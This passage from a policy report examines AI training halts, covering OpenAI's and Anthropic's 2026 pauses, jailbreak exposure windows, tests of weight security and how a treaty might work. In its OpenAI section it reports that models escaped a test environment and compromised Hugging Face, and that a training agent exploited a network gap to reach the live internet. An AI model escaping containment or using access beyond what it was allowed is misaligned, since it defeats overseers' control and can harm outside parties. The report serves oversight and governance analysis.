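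A five-month delay gives software companies time to fix flaws. SecureBio considers attack easier than defence in biology, so the same delay would probably help less there. Training continued in this case too. Anthropic planned to refine its new safeguards on an upcoming, less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos Preview widely.

### How long safeguards hold and how safe weights are

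For a closed model, a trial after training may be enough if safeguards hold and the weights stay secure until the result arrives. Both conditions can be at least partly measured.

AISI's figures of 10 minutes and seven hours measure the effort a jailbreak takes. Setting a halt rule also requires knowing how often outsiders find one and how long the developer takes to fix it. If outsiders found a universal jailbreak every 30 days and each fix took three days, the model would be exposed for 10% of the time, or about a week during a 75-day trial. If fixes took 15 days, it would be exposed for half of the trial. Developers could report both numbers to inspectors without revealing how the jailbreaks work. Researchers should also measure how long novices need, since AISI's times are for experts.

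Good evidence on the theft of model weights is harder to get, because a company may not detect every theft. Governments could hire skilled teams to try to steal a harmless file of the same size from the systems that store the weights. If 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% would require about 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful. The result would apply only to attackers no better than those teams.

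## What has triggered pauses in training so far

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model, partly to better protect the weights from theft. OpenAI had halted some of its own training twice since July. No human uplift trial led to any of these pauses, and neither company gave biological risk as a reason.

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
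|---|---|---|---|
| Work halted | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | One training run, then all training and testing of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Evidence | A break-in by OpenAI's models at another company, and tests of hacking ability | An agent that reached the internet during training | No incident; a decision to require better security and alignment |
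| Time needed | None for the break-in, a few days for the tests | At most a week from the incident to the wider halt | Does not apply |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then gradually restored this work under tighter controls.

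A second warning came from tests of Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so testing for this ability doesn't require human participants. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

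On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and tests to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. This resembles the idea of ending a halt by testing a smaller model that the halt still permits, although OpenAI was testing for misbehaviour, not for how much the model helps novices.

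It is hard to tell which piece of evidence triggered the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to the company's safety policy, which it says committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is worded a little more weakly. It requires adequate safeguards during the development of such a model, so training has to stop only if they aren't ready. OpenAI also didn't publish the dates of the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, they had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Several worries probably contributed to the decision. That is a sensible way for a company to decide, but it would be a poor model for a treaty, because other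 states need to know in advance which result obliges everyone to stop.

The September pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported a week after the incident. The company explained that in its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

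OpenAI paused training because an assumption had failed, without first measuring how much harm could follow. A rule on biological risk could work the same way. A developer might argue that its next model is safe because novices can't carry out the laboratory work even with good advice, or because its filters will block dangerous questions. If a trial showed that novices could do the work, or someone found a jailbreak that got past the filters (which can happen within hours), the developer would have to suspend training until it had a new argument.

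On 28 September, OpenAI moved further in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that standard, a run would halt by default if its safety argument were missing.

OpenAI had promised to continue the September pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. That doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since any large system has flaws and these may have been minor. But OpenAI had judged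 for itself whether it had met the conditions, and states bound by a halt rule would want outsiders to check before training resumed.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Axios reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Three months later, Anthropic delayed its own training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as explaining that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January because its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety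 concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to halting training without waiting for evidence of danger. It prevents a run from starting until Anthropic is satisfied about safety. It also relies on an informal forecast, since Anthropic must have expected the next model to be capable enough to need the higher standard. But it sets no condition that anyone else could check, and Anthropic itself will decide in January whether it is satisfied.

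Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying, either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was turning to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that someone would expose it. Both could be partly right, because a delay in pretraining frees chips and staff for reinforcement learning. An inspector could settle this by looking at Anthropic's earlier training schedule and at how it uses its chips between November and January.

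Anthropic is also experimenting with a shorter wait after training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Fourteen days is enough for quick tests and for desk-based trials like those of Mythos Preview, but not for a laboratory trial.

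Anthropic treated the misuse of its models differently. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had recently postponed some releases because the filters meant to block misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. This precedent suggests that if a trial found that a model gave novices dangerous help, Anthropic would first hold back the release and improve the filters. It might see no need to stop training.

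### A threshold that accepts forecasts

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it describes a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes this acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The acceleration it had observed from its current models was not enough to meet the threshold.

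A developer can therefore set a threshold that a forecast alone is enough to cross, and then declare that it has been crossed. A biological threshold could work the same way. It would be crossed if novices reached a 25% success rate with a current model, or if the developer expected them to reach that rate with the next one.

But the declaration committed Anthropic to little. Under the policy as Williams and Freund describe it, a company that reaches this threshold has to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, but those goals are not binding. In an earlier version, Anthropic had promised more at a lower threshold, where it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Twenty days after the filing, Amodei attributed the delay in pretraining to security and alignment, not the threshold. A company can more easily rely on a forecast when the forecast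 commits it to so little. Anthropic might have demanded stronger evidence before making the declaration if doing so had stopped all frontier training.

Anthropic also had much better data than anyone forecasting biological uplift. Forecasters of laboratory uplift have only one large trial to work from, while Anthropic can follow the pace of its own research from month to month. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News.

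### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic was not required to delay pretraining. Nine months earlier, on 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy had dropped the commitment to pause when safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, the first of which relied mainly on the evidence on biology. The company had hoped that models would cross thresholds clearly, which would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. They did well on most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but good scores weren't enough to show that the risk was high. To find out, the company had supported an extensive laboratory trial. This was probably Active Site's trial, whose paper had appeared six days earlier. Anthropic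 called the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

This account of the evidence lag comes from a company that wanted to act on trial results. Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards, which it could do alone and at a reasonable cost. But it admitted that its own doubts were a weak reason to ask the rest of the industry to do the same.

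Anthropic's other two reasons for dropping the commitment had nothing to do with trials. The first was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and regulation was moving slowly. The second was that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards needed for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company that committed to pause until such protection exists could have to stop for years while rivals continue. Faster and larger trials would have removed some of the ambiguity, but Anthropic would still have had strong reasons to drop the commitment.

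Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that it had not reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. The November declaration fits this explanation, since Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold when this no longer threatened its training. Any halt rule that relies on a developer's own measurements would create the same incentive, which is a good reason to have someone else run the trials.

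Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. A pause would have credibly signaled that a leading company considered the risks serious, and it might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead won't have that effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

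Some critics also felt misled, because they had understood the commitment as binding. It had always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. A later version required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since several companies were usually close together in capability, Anthropic could probably have invoked that exception whenever a pause became a burden.

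Williams and Freund ended up more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break under pressure. They also argued that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei partly answers that criticism in his November essay, where he proposes a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

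The old commitment also lacked a rule for ambiguous results. OpenAI treated such a result as grounds for action in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level. That standard would be very strict in biology, where quick tests have been unable to rule out serious uplift since at least May 2025. A workable standard would have to specify the smallest uplift that a trial must rule out.

### No halt after an uplift trial

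No training halt appears to have followed a human uplift trial. The record for OpenAI is fairly complete, because Fortune described the August pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted the September pause as its second. Anthropic's best-known response to laboratory evidence was to rewrite its policy.

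OpenAI and Anthropic have both come close to their own biological thresholds, and both responded with safeguards. Anthropic added filters in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI's models approached the "High" level for biology the next month, the company strengthened its protections, expanded testing and consulted outside experts, according to its own account in August 2026. Its policy didn't require a halt, because the High level restricts only release, and restrictions on development begin at the Critical level.

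The only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift, so it would not have triggered a halt rule based on uplift. Developers might still respond to an alarming trial, but nobody yet knows what a company would do if a quarter of novices succeeded.

A laboratory trial would have been too slow in any case. OpenAI's tests of Astra took a few days. If a standing team had instead begun a laboratory trial on 7 August, the result would have arrived 75 days later, on 21 October, after OpenAI had ended both of its pauses.

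### From single companies to states

The three halts answer some practical objections to a binding rule. Developers can stop frontier training within days and restart it without losing the work. A short halt also seems financially bearable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it disclosed its delay, according to ABC News, though other news may have moved them.

These halts are much less informative about long ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can tolerate a voluntary pause if it is shorter than the company's lead, or if the company expects rivals to lose time too. Waiting for a single laboratory trial takes about 11 weeks even with a standing team, and a halt that developers lift in steps would need a trial at each step. No company has accepted a halt that long on its own. An agreement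 among rivals would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, so the shortness of these halts is not evidence that a longer, shared one would be impossible, but it does suggest that a shared halt would fail quickly if members suspected each other of cheating.

The companies also had a direct interest in stopping. A model that breaks out of its test environment can damage its developer's systems and expose the developer to lawsuits, and a thief who copies the weights takes the company's most valuable property. But if a model helps a novice start an outbreak, most of the harm falls on people with no connection to the company. Companies may therefore be quicker to halt training voluntarily over hacking and loss of control than over biological risks, where a binding rule would make more difference.

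Amodei prefers blocking training to limiting the computation available for AI research, because a block gives companies that want to resume a reason to make their models safer. According to Johnson, Amodei would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. A national regulator could make that decision instead of the developer, inspect the developer's chips and punish violations. States have no regulator above them, so a treaty between them would have to specify which work stops, what evidence is needed to stop it, and who can end the pause.

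No agreement between states appears to require a halt to training based on the result of an uplift trial. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no provisions on AI models. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would be used to report incidents like those that twice led OpenAI to stop training. The two governments could also use it to share an alarming trial result on the day they learned of it, even before agreeing on what either would have to do in response.
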